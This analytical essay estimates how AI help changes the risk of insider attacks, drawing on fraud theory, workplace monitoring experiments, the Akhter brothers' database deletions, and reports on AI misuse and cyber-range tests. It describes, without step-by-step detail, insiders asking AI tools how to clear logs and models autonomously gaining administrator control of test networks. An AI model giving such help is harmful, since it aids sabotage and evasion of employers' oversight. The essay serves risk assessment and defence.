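Some theories treat ability as a separate factor. In 2004 David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson added capability to the fraud triangle to make a "fraud diamond". Carcello and Hermanson (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, describe capability as including knowledge, skill, position and the ability to handle stress. They argue that without capability no fraud will occur, even if the person has an incentive, an opportunity and an excuse.

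Wolfe and Hermanson mostly used "capability" to mean a person's position in the organisation, the intelligence to exploit weak controls, confidence, and a talent for lying and for pressuring colleagues to go along. Their argument therefore doesn't imply that technical skill is the bottleneck. The clerk has plenty of capability in this sense. She holds the right job, knows that nobody looks at invoices under $5,000, and can chat calmly with the auditor, none of which requires programming.

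Most of what the diamond adds is therefore already in the simple model under other names. Position is largely access, and knowing which invoices nobody looks at is knowledge of the organisation. It is also unclear how much the diamond improves on the triangle. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* (2015) notes that researchers had not tested the triangle against rivals such as the diamond.

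Donn Parker's list of skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motives puts more emphasis on technical skill, partly because it has to cover outside hackers too. An outsider has to acquire these without the employer's help. A clerk who commits payment fraud gets most of them from her employer, who trained her on the payment system, let her learn which invoices get checked, gave her a computer and authorised her to approve payments. She needs only a motive of her own, and employers sometimes give employees a motive too.

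### Taking away one condition at a time

Suppose that one thing changes before the clerk's first false payment, and everything else stays the same.

| What changes | What happens to the fraud |
|---|---|
| A relative pays off her mortgage arrears | She could still do it, but has lost her main reason |
| She can no longer tell herself it is a loan | She may stop, if the excuse was what made it bearable |
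| The company takes away her right to approve payments | She needs a colleague's help, password or unlocked computer |
| A manager phones every new supplier before the first payment | The manager will probably discover it at once |
| She forgets everything she knows about programming | Nothing changes |
| She forgets how to use the payment system | She can't commit the fraud, but she can't do her job either |

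The result depends on the crime. An administrator planning a logic bomb who forgot how to program would have to find the code elsewhere or abandon the attack.

How much technical skill helps an insider also depends on the access she already has. A clerk who can approve her own payments would gain very little from becoming an expert programmer. If the company takes that right away, the same expertise might help her steal a colleague's password.

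### Sixteen call centres

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses an experiment in which a telephone fundraising company changed only how it monitored its callers. The callers, based at 16 sites, asked people to donate to charities and other non-profit organisations, and their pay rose with the number of pledges they reported. A caller could therefore earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, the company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors and deducted any pledge they denied.

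Each check cost as much as the original call, so the company wanted to know how few it needed. In June 1994 it began checking 25% of pledges at four sites but passed on only some of the bad results, so callers saw what looked like a checking rate of 10%, 5%, 2% or zero. Neither they nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore count false pledges that the callers thought had gone unnoticed.

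Some donors change their minds, so the study focused on suspicious pledges, where the phone number was disconnected or the person said they had never agreed to give. There were about three more suspicious pledges per 100 verified pledges when the apparent rate of checking was zero than when it was 25%. That is a large increase, because the average was about two per 100. Rates in between had smaller, uneven effects.

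Nagin and colleagues explain the choice with a mathematical model. Leaving out some details, a caller will fake one more pledge if

*b × (1 − m) > D + C*

where *b* is the bonus for a pledge, *m* is the share of pledges the company checks, *D* is the expected cost of a higher risk of dismissal, and *C* is how bad the caller feels about cheating. Less checking makes the left side larger and *D* smaller, so cheating becomes more attractive. But a caller with a large enough *C* won't cheat even if nobody is checking. Skill doesn't appear in the condition, because anyone who can report a real pledge can report a false one.

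The callers differed a lot, and the typical caller made almost no suspicious pledges. At the site where checking seemed to have stopped, 16 of the 39 surveyed callers had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first, compared with 24 of 117 at the other three sites.

Willison (2000), in *Understanding and Addressing Criminal Opportunity*, mentions a rule of thumb among security staff that 25% of people are dishonest whenever possible, 25% are always honest, and the honesty of the other 50% depends on the controls and their own motivation. The call centre results support the idea that some people respond to controls and others don't, but not the exact percentages.

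Callers who got away with a suspicious pledge one week tended to make more the next. That could be because habitual cheats cheat every week, so Nagin and colleagues also made estimates using only the differences created by the checking rates the company had set. On those estimates, each unreported suspicious pledge led to roughly 0.7 or 0.8 more the following week. Callers who thought the company treated them well responded less strongly, which fits the research on grievances.

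The experiment has weaknesses. The company assigned the four checking rates at random, but callers had chosen where to work. Only one site started with no apparent checking, so something else about that site could have contributed to its results. Suspicious pledges among the surveyed callers there rose from 81 to 124 between the first and second weeks, but also from 17 to 28 at the site where the apparent rate stayed at 10%. Later changes in the rates at the sites helped the researchers separate the effect of checking from other differences between them, but the experiment covered only one company, which had high staff turnover.

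### Stealing from 392 restaurants

A larger study, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013 draft; published 2015), looked at what happens when monitoring increases. It used records from 392 American restaurants in five chains. All the restaurants adopted software that searched their sales records for six well-known ways of stealing. In the most common one, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing, and keeps the cash. Every week the software sent the manager a list of likely thefts and the staff responsible.

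The restaurants got the software at different times, set by the supplier's installation schedule rather than by how much theft each restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that had just started using it with others that had not. The supplier also ran the software on records from before the installation, so the researchers could count earlier thefts, which the managers had never seen.

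Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The dollar amount is small because the software reported only blatant cases, to avoid accusing innocent staff. Weekly revenue rose by far more, about $2,975 or 7%. Some of that increase may have come from a drop in theft that the software couldn't detect, but Pierce and colleagues think waiters also worked harder to earn tips once stealing became riskier.

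Theft fell mainly because waiters who still knew how to steal did it less, rather than because the restaurants replaced thieves with honest people. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, theft fell by five or six cents per hour worked, about the same as for restaurants as a whole. Most of the managers they interviewed were reluctant to fire anyone, since they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. Many seem to have just told the staff about the software.

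The draft of Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) concludes that misconduct is "primarily" a result of management policies rather than individual ethics. The published version concludes only that it is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because more than three quarters of the detected theft continued.

The study has other limits. The restaurants did not get the software in a random order. They also began receiving rankings of their waiters' productivity at the same time, which could have affected revenue. Bartenders, who were not ranked, showed similar improvements, although the fall in their thefts was less certain. Some waiters may have switched to stealing food or alcohol, which the software did not track.

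### From false pledges to computer attacks

Both studies involved small sums and mild punishments. A caller with a few false pledges lost the bonus for those pledges, while an administrator who wipes a server may go to prison. People facing a much larger punishment might respond more strongly to a small chance of getting caught, or might never consider the crime.

The results probably apply best to employees who commit fraud like the clerk's or quietly copy files. Like the callers and waiters, they use permissions they already have and usually hope to keep their jobs, so they have something to lose if monitoring catches them.

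They apply less well to sabotage for revenge. An administrator who has just been fired has no job left to lose, so the part of *D* that comes from dismissal is zero. Some saboteurs may even want the victim to know who did it. Better monitoring may help catch these people, but the employer can't count on it to deter them. Removing their access, including any account left open after dismissal, is likely to matter more.

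Neither study measures how much skill matters when it is scarce. In the call centres, the skilled share, *s*, was close to 100% from the start, so opportunity was bound to matter more than skill. To measure that, we still need an experiment that keeps the checking the same and gives some staff a new technical ability.

### When skill creates the opportunity

Opportunity depends partly on the employee, as well as on what the employer provides, such as an unchecked invoice, because some people see openings that others miss. Cressey's theory allows for this, since the embezzler has to realise that abusing the position would solve the problem. Wolfe and Hermanson argued that it takes a capable person to recognise an opening and use it repeatedly. If so, the number of employees with an opportunity depends partly on how skilled they are, so the simple model's conditions overlap here too.

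This is a serious objection, but much of the ability involved isn't technical. The council employee noticed that colleagues didn't lock their computers, and Cressey's accountant knew what auditors looked for. The student in CERT's files who decrypted a password file to reach his professor's account is a better example of technical skill creating an opportunity, but such cases were rare even among attacks that used programming.

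Cases where technical skill is the bottleneck could become more common as employers improve their controls. Suppose 1,000 employees at various companies have a motive and the necessary access. Of these, 300 have an opening that anyone could use. Another 100 have one that only a skilled programmer could use, and 20 of those 100 are skilled programmers. That makes 320 possible attacks. If everyone had perfect technical help, there would be 400.

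If the employers add controls to 200 of the easy openings, the effect depends on whether they stop everyone or only people without technical skill.

| | Possible attacks | With perfect technical help |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 320 | 400 |
| New controls stop everyone | 120 | 200 |
| New controls stop only the unskilled | 160 | 400 |

If the controls work against skilled and unskilled insiders alike, they more than offset the effect of technical help. Even with perfect help, there would be only 200 attacks, compared with 320 before employers introduced the controls. If the controls stop only unskilled insiders, they work nearly as well before insiders get technical help, cutting attacks from 320 to 160. But perfect help would then cancel the whole benefit and multiply attacks by two and a half.

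Real controls vary in how much technical skill helps an insider get past them. Suppose a clerk tries to add false suppliers to the payment system. A manager who phones each new supplier, using a number the clerk didn't provide, will stop most of them, however well the clerk can program. A second approval that depends only on a colleague's password will stop the clerk only until she learns the password or finds a technical way round it. The more an employer relies on controls like the password, the more exposed it is to anything that spreads technical skill, including AI.

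## What have insiders and other attackers used AI for so far?

The most detailed public record of an insider using AI in an attack probably comes from the case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who lost their jobs at a US government contractor in February 2025. Over the next hour, Muneeb deleted about 96 government databases and asked an AI tool how to cover his tracks. The tool may have saved him some time, but he could delete the databases because his employer had not closed his account. Most other evidence about attackers' use of AI concerns outsiders, and researchers disagree about how much AI helps people who lack skill.

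### The Akhter brothers

The brothers worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Bloomberg identified it as Opexus, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. Both men had been convicted of hacking in 2015, and Muneeb went to prison for three years and three months and Sohaib for two years. Some of those crimes were also insider attacks. In 2014, Muneeb had an IT job at the Department of Homeland Security and Sohaib worked at the State Department through a contractor, and they used their access to download sensitive information.

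Muneeb and Sohaib were misusing their access at the new company before it dismissed them. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in a database, and the password was later used to break into that person's email. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, which doesn't mention any use of AI at this stage.

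The company fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, after discovering Sohaib's conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb gets in |
| 4:56 | Muneeb deletes a first database |
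| 4:58 | He deletes a Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says the authorities will probably raid the house |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks a second question about clearing logs |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files to a USB drive |

On this timeline the deletions took 56 minutes, but when the department announced the verdict, it said they took several hours. Three days later, someone wiped both brothers' work laptops.

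Many of the databases held requests that the public had made for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost the requests received between February 14 and 18, and that another lost a month of records. Since the first group lost only a few days of requests, those agencies were probably able to restore most of the older material from backups.

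Muneeb had also taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. According to the indictment, he used them to get into strangers' email accounts hundreds of times, and in December 2025 he booked a flight with someone else's airline miles. He wrote scripts to try the stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website, so he could program at least a little, possibly with help.

On April 15, 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day, but during the hearing he told the judge that pleading guilty was not his own choice, and withdrew. He then chose to represent himself. Before withdrawing, he had also signed a statement of facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum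 Opinion and Order* (2026) allowed prosecutors to use against him.

A jury convicted Sohaib on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court first set his sentencing for September 9. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, but does not identify which brother it is for. There seems to be no public report yet of a sentence for either brother.

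### What the AI tool changed

Muneeb deleted his first database three minutes before the first question to an AI tool listed in the indictment, so he seems to have already known how to do that. Prosecutors say the brothers used the tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed, so it may have helped with other tasks, but both questions in the indictment are about clearing logs.

The indictment doesn't name the tool or include its answers, but it says that the brothers deleted event logs, which suggests that Muneeb found working instructions somewhere. He could probably have found them without AI. Davis Lu, the developer who sabotaged Eaton's systems in 2019, used ordinary internet searches to look up how to hide his activity.

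If the tool helped, it probably saved Muneeb time, which mattered because the company could have noticed the open account at any moment. He deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. If each of the two answers saved him five minutes compared with a web search, that gave him time to delete about 17 databases, or 18% of the total. This estimate is generous because he may have run out of databases to delete before he ran out of time.

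The effect of access is much easier to see, because the brothers' situations were unusually similar. They lost the same job in the same meeting, both had been to prison for hacking, and both could have asked an AI tool for help. The company had disabled Sohaib's account, so he couldn't get in, but Muneeb's still worked, and he destroyed about 96 databases. The indictment doesn't explain why the company closed only one account.

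Two people are a very small sample, and Sohaib might have found another way in if his brother Muneeb hadn't said he was still connected. Still, closing Muneeb's account at 4:50 would probably have prevented all of that afternoon's deletions. Without the AI tool, Muneeb would probably have been just as able to delete the data but found it slightly harder to hide what he had done.

His attempt to hide the attack went badly. Prosecutors reconstructed it almost minute by minute, and his questions to the AI tool became evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, which announced the arrests in December 2025, reports that Muneeb asked about the logs roughly one minute after deleting the Homeland Security database, which is hard to explain as routine maintenance. An insider who asks an AI tool for help hiding an attack may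 create a new record of it.

All this happened in early 2025, and Muneeb asked the tool questions. Many current systems can also run commands and work through a long task by themselves, so the case is a poor guide to what an insider could get from AI now.

### Few other insiders on record

Few other public cases show in any detail what an insider asked an AI system to do during an attack. Such use may not be rare, since the questions become public only if investigators find them and prosecutors think them worth mentioning. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that incident reports rarely specify which models people used, and that systematic evidence on how AI helps with fraud and cybercrime is lacking.

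AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned, but those reports are likely to miss people like Muneeb. Administrators clear logs for legitimate reasons, such as freeing up disk space. An AI company that sees one question about clearing logs, and doesn't know that the customer lost his job nine minutes earlier, has little reason to investigate.

In its 2026 report, Verizon counts 45% of employees as regular users of AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Uploading company data to unapproved AI services has become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on leaks, and source code is uploaded most often. Most of these employees are presumably trying to work faster, so these incidents don't meet the definition of an insider attack.

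These figures make future court cases harder to interpret. If attackers use AI about as often as their colleagues do, nearly half of new insider cases could involve an AI user even if AI made no difference to any attack. To show uplift, an investigator would need to establish that the person could not have done the same thing as quickly, or at all, with a search engine or a manual.

### North Korean IT workers

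AI seems to have made a bigger difference to people trying to become insiders. For several years North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mostly to earn money for the state. The workers apply under stolen or borrowed identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the laptops employers send and keep them running, so the workers appear to be in the country.

One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, kept laptops for such workers in her home. The Justice Department said her scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

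The workers used to need technical skill to get hired, and North Korea trained them for years. In a threat report published in August 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described workers who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, complete coding tests and then do the job. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Anthropic said the regime's capacity to train people had been a bottleneck, and that AI had removed that bottleneck.

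Anthropic could see what these people asked for, but had to infer what they could have done without AI. A worker who asks for help with every task may be unable to do the work alone, or may be holding several jobs at once. The evidence does show people relying on AI throughout a job, which is much more than asking it two questions about logs.

Here, help with skill gives attackers access. Suppose a government has 1,000 people willing to infiltrate foreign companies, and 200 of them can pass a technical interview. If AI help lets another 400 pass, the number who could get inside triples, even though employers' permissions and people's motives haven't changed. Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor also used skill to gain access, but spent more than a year contributing code to do it.

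Getting hired under a false name is fraud, but it isn't yet an insider attack in the sense used here. Many of these workers mainly want the salary, and some do the job well enough to avoid being fired. Others have stolen data and demanded money to keep it private. The distinction may not reassure employers, since a worker who starts out collecting a salary has the same access as one who came to steal.

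Even with AI, the workers still need a plausible identity, a bank account and usually someone like Chapman to look after a laptop. An employer that interviews finalists in person, or makes them collect their equipment from an office, can stop an applicant who would now pass a coding test.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published collection of AI misuse cases comes from the same company. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The paper does not separate insiders from outsiders, and many of the techniques it lists, such as phishing, are ones that outsiders use to get in.

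People used Claude mostly to prepare for attacks. About two thirds of the accounts sought help developing malware, and 84% sought help avoiding detection, a broad category that would include Muneeb Akhter's question. Far fewer used it for work inside a victim's network, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers there.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the person was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model during live attacks, as well as to prepare for them.

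They conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration here means getting an AI system to link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human direction. If that is right, a person's ability to program could soon be a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

Part of their evidence is that a person's technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used correlated about as weakly (0.27).

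The other part is a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but received the maximum score of 100. The attackers had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the operation itself, and they broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

The weak correlation doesn't show that skill matters little to an attack's success. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict success. One component of the score is how much the model contributed. Skilled people may need less help from it, which would lower the correlation even if they did more damage. The study also covers only people whose misuse Anthropic noticed, so it leaves out anyone who used Claude more discreetly or used another company's model.

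The evidence for orchestration is thinner, because ATT&CK has no category for it and the study could not count it across all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues rely mainly on the spying campaign, whose organisers were not beginners. Building a system that can run an attack takes technical skill, at least until AI can do the building too. They warn that AI will be able to, and that people with little skill will then be able to build and operate such systems.

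The later stages of an attack matter most for insiders, who start with some of the access that an outsider has to gain. In the second half of the year, requests for help finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for phishing help fell by 8.6%. A dismissed administrator has little use for a phishing email but might want help finding an account that still works. An accounts clerk who can already approve false payments may not need help with either.

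### How much of it was new?

Verizon's 2026 report uses 11 months of Anthropic's data, so it does not provide an independent check on the company's findings. It gives a median of 15 techniques per attacker, against 16 in the full year's data. Some attackers sought help with as many as 40 or 50. (Guru and colleagues remark that a breadth of 16 might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation five years ago. It now describes the middle of a list of banned customers.)

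Verizon also found that most of the AI-assisted malware work involved well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 known pieces of malware already used the same technique. Less than 2.5% of the observations (fewer than 250 of 9,897) involved a technique with one known example or none.

So AI mostly helped people make things that already existed. That can still help beginners a great deal, because someone who can't find, understand or adapt any of the 55 existing programs may be able to describe what they want to a chatbot. The low rate of novelty is therefore a reason to worry less about experts inventing new weapons, but it is much less reassuring about beginners catching up with what experts could already do.

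### What cybercrime forums show

Beginners have long had other ways to catch up. The hackers of the 1980s mostly built their own tools. From the 1990s on, newcomers could start with tools someone else had written, and later they could rent a complete service with customer support. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge and other universities argued that much of the work behind these services had become dull maintenance that left workers bored and underpaid.

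*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked at what AI had changed in this market. The researchers collected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read about 3,200 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 others.

AI had done little to lower the skill barrier. People who could already program used it to check for errors and look up code they would once have copied from a website. People with little skill found ready-made scripts more useful than "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and the AI writes it. The biggest changes were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as fake social media accounts, manipulated search results and some romance scams.

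Hughes and colleagues also found little discussion of whether "dark AI" products, which sellers advertise as chatbots without safety restrictions, were useful. Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products, whose restrictions seem to have hindered them.

By July 2026, the extended collection held 175,290 discussions. Interest in Claude had risen sharply early that year, and vibe coding had spread but still worked only for people who already had skills.

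This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of less skilled people taking on live attacks. The studies may differ partly because they sampled different people. Anthropic's sample consists of people who got far enough with AI to get banned. The forum sample includes people who tried AI and gave up, but it may miss those who succeeded and saw no reason to tell anyone. Neither study measured how often people completed an attack with and without AI, so we can't determine from them how much AI helped unskilled attackers.

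The forum results may also understate how much AI could help an insider. Newcomers to these forums want company and standing in a community as much as technical knowledge, and a chatbot can't provide company or standing. An employee who wants revenge on a manager doesn't need a criminal community and has good reason to avoid one. Forum users could attack widely used software with ready-made scripts instead of AI. Many insiders would not have that alternative, because the scripts may not work on a system that exists only inside one company.

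## What can AI coding help change for someone already inside?

An employee can't download a ready-made script to damage a system that exists only inside their company, but can now ask an AI model to write one. This changes little for most of an insider attack, because code isn't what the employee lacks. The main exception is getting from an ordinary account to an administrator's, which used to take rare skill. In test results published on December 1, 2026, two OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network without human help in every run that finished.

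### Where code helps and where it doesn't

AI coding help doesn't give anyone a motive for an insider attack, such as a grievance or a debt. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals much, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

AI coding could still affect whether an angry employee attacks. One graphic artist altered his employer's website on the day he learned of his suspension. Someone like him could now ask for a program and have it within minutes. An employee who had to learn the skills first used to have a few evenings to calm down, though nobody knows how many attacks that delay prevented.

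Insiders usually know what is worth taking or breaking, and they can't get that knowledge from a model that has never seen the company. Code becomes useful when they have a lot of material to sort. In MITRE's experiment, the people playing thieves took whatever they could find. A program that sorted thousands of files by subject would let a thief copy fewer and better ones, which is less likely to attract attention. Attackers already want this sort of help. Guru and colleagues found that 56% of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude to collect data from computers.

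An insider may need no code to do harm, as when a manager approves a false invoice. Coding help matters more when the attack has to reach many machines, happen after the insider has left, or work the first time. A current model would probably have found the programming error that made one administrator's logic bomb fail.

Hiding an attack can mean a quick clean-up or years of deception. Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear logs, which takes a few commands. A long fraud is harder to hide because the thief has to keep producing invoices, statements or personnel records that agree with one another. The accountant who kept a fake employee on a client's payroll for six years must have done a good deal of this. Software could generate the paperwork and check it for contradictions just as thoroughly after several years, which might keep some frauds going much longer. But it would not help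 against a manager who phones the supplier or a customer who notices that money is missing.

Turning stolen goods or data into money depends less on programming, since a thief with a stolen customer list still needs a buyer. But AI could replace a partner who provided technical help, such as the rival company's employee who emailed a salesman a keystroke logger. The insider would then not have to share the money with that partner or risk the partner going to the police.

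AI might also replace an accomplice who has no technical skill. When a bank requires two employees to approve a transfer, a dishonest employee has to persuade the other. If software can take over the second employee's account, the first doesn't need to persuade anyone. Taking over the account is a way of gaining access, which is the part of an insider attack that better coding help could change most.

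### Turning skill into access

Martin and Mercer say that insiders typically acquire more access than their jobs give them. Few of the insiders in the case files used technical skill to do this. One who did was a student who decrypted a password file.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has shown that models can do this kind of work by themselves. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. AISI planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in its hardest one, which is described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

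Zero Energy imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on individual machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for it. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

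GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both Astra models ran experiments on the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Because there were only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network could plausibly be as low as 74%, which would still be very high.

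Progress had been fast. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones, though it succeeded in only three of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In other tests, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at multi-step attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

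### How the test differs from a real workplace

The Zero Energy network had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection. In a real company, someone might have stopped the attack before it finished.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make the public versions refuse. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of ways to get round those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack with many steps would need many requests to get through. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows features that protect stored passwords.

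Another departure from the plan makes the test more relevant to insiders. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them, so they began as if they already had a foothold inside. Employees have such a foothold, as well as a valid login, which the models lacked. The mistake makes the test less suitable for judging outsiders, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test models with and without a foothold separately next time.

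The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a test that comes closer to an employee's position. It gave Claude Mythos one stolen employee login, though a real employee would already have one. The model took administrator control on every attempt and found its own route to higher privileges, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen based its scores on the network's logs rather than the models' own reports. Claude Mythos scored 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, so the ability was far from universal among the models it tested.

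If this works in real companies, more employees could do serious damage. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, 200 of them administrators, and 1% of each group wants to wreck the servers. Without help, only the two administrators in that 1% could do it. If AI lets six of the other 98 people gain an administrator's powers, there are eight possible attackers instead of two. Employers try to control this risk by giving powerful accounts to few people and watching them closely, but that protects them much less if someone can turn an ordinary account into a powerful one.

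The time a model takes limits which insiders could benefit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while Muneeb Akhter deleted 96 databases in under an hour. A dismissed employee whose account might close at any moment can't count on having five hours, but someone still employed could leave a model running overnight.

AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It does say that a person steering the model might improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". An employee could tell the model which server matters and when the security staff go home. But they might also make the results worse by interfering, or by losing their nerve when the first alert appears.

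### Reasons to expect less

Most recorded insiders would have had little use for any of this, because their attacks involved no programming.

Attackers have also been slow to ask AI for help with the later stages of an attack. Only 22.5% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to help gain higher privileges or cause the final damage. But their data ends in March 2026, before OpenAI released either Astra model, and customers had less reason to ask for help with tasks the models did badly.

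Newer evidence shows attackers using AI to do familiar things faster. In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes the agency's view that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The NCSC was describing attacks on organisations in general, not attacks by insiders. If insiders use AI in the same way, they will mostly look for unclosed accounts and shared passwords, so employers can remove much of the benefit by fixing those problems.

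Asking an AI for help can leave evidence, as Akhter's questions did. An insider can avoid the AI company's records by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Safeguards such as monitoring and user limits can't reliably carry over to these models, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

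In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. It has since measured a smaller gap, but doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in closed models. An insider using a private model still has to act on the employer's network, though. Logging in to an unfamiliar server leaves the same record there whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a book.

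Employers can use AI to look for weaknesses before an insider does. The AI Security Institute tried this on a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed a misconfiguration that let malicious actors impersonate other users. An employee could use a flaw like this to gain a colleague's access.

It is doubtful that most employers will keep up. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that a company risks taking down its own systems if it lets a model experiment on them, while an attacker experiments on somebody else's. Chismon expects attacks to grow as a result.

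### A rough estimate

Invented numbers can show how much hangs on each of these arguments. Suppose that insiders carry out 20 attacks a year across a group of companies, and that 1.5 of them involve programming, the same 7.5% as in CERT's 2008 count. Assume that AI adds 5% to the 18.5 simple attacks, since nearly everyone in a position to commit them already could, and quadruples the programmed ones:

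*18.5 × 1.05 + 1.5 × 4 = 19.4 + 6 = 25.4 attacks*

The total number of attacks rises by about 27%. If a programmed attack does ten times as much damage as a simple one, total damage more than doubles, from 33.5 units to 79.4, where one unit is the damage from a simple attack.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Rise in attacks | Rise in damage |
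|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 137% |
| AI adds no simple attacks | 23% | 134% |
| Programmed attacks only double | 12% | 48% |
| Programmed attacks start at 3 of the 20, not 1.5 | 49% | 193% |
| A programmed attack costs three times as much, not ten | 27% | 63% |
| The extra programmed attacks cost no more than simple ones | 27% | 16% |
| The extra programmed attacks replace simple ones | 5% | 124% |

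The rise in the number of attacks depends mostly on programmed attacks quadrupling. In the simple multiplicative model, spreading the skill alone can quadruple them only if at most a quarter of the people with the motive, access and opportunity already have it. AI could also quadruple them by giving access to people who didn't have it, as in the organisation where eight people instead of two could wreck the servers. If neither happens, the total number of attacks barely changes.

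The rise in damage depends just as much on how much each attack costs the victim. With the other assumptions unchanged, damage doubles only if a programmed attack costs about six times as much as a simple one. The case files give little support for a gap that large. In the technology companies that CERT studied, people in non-technical jobs caused most of the biggest losses. A beginner with an AI model may also do less harm than the experienced administrators behind the worst sabotage, so the sixth row is worth taking seriously.

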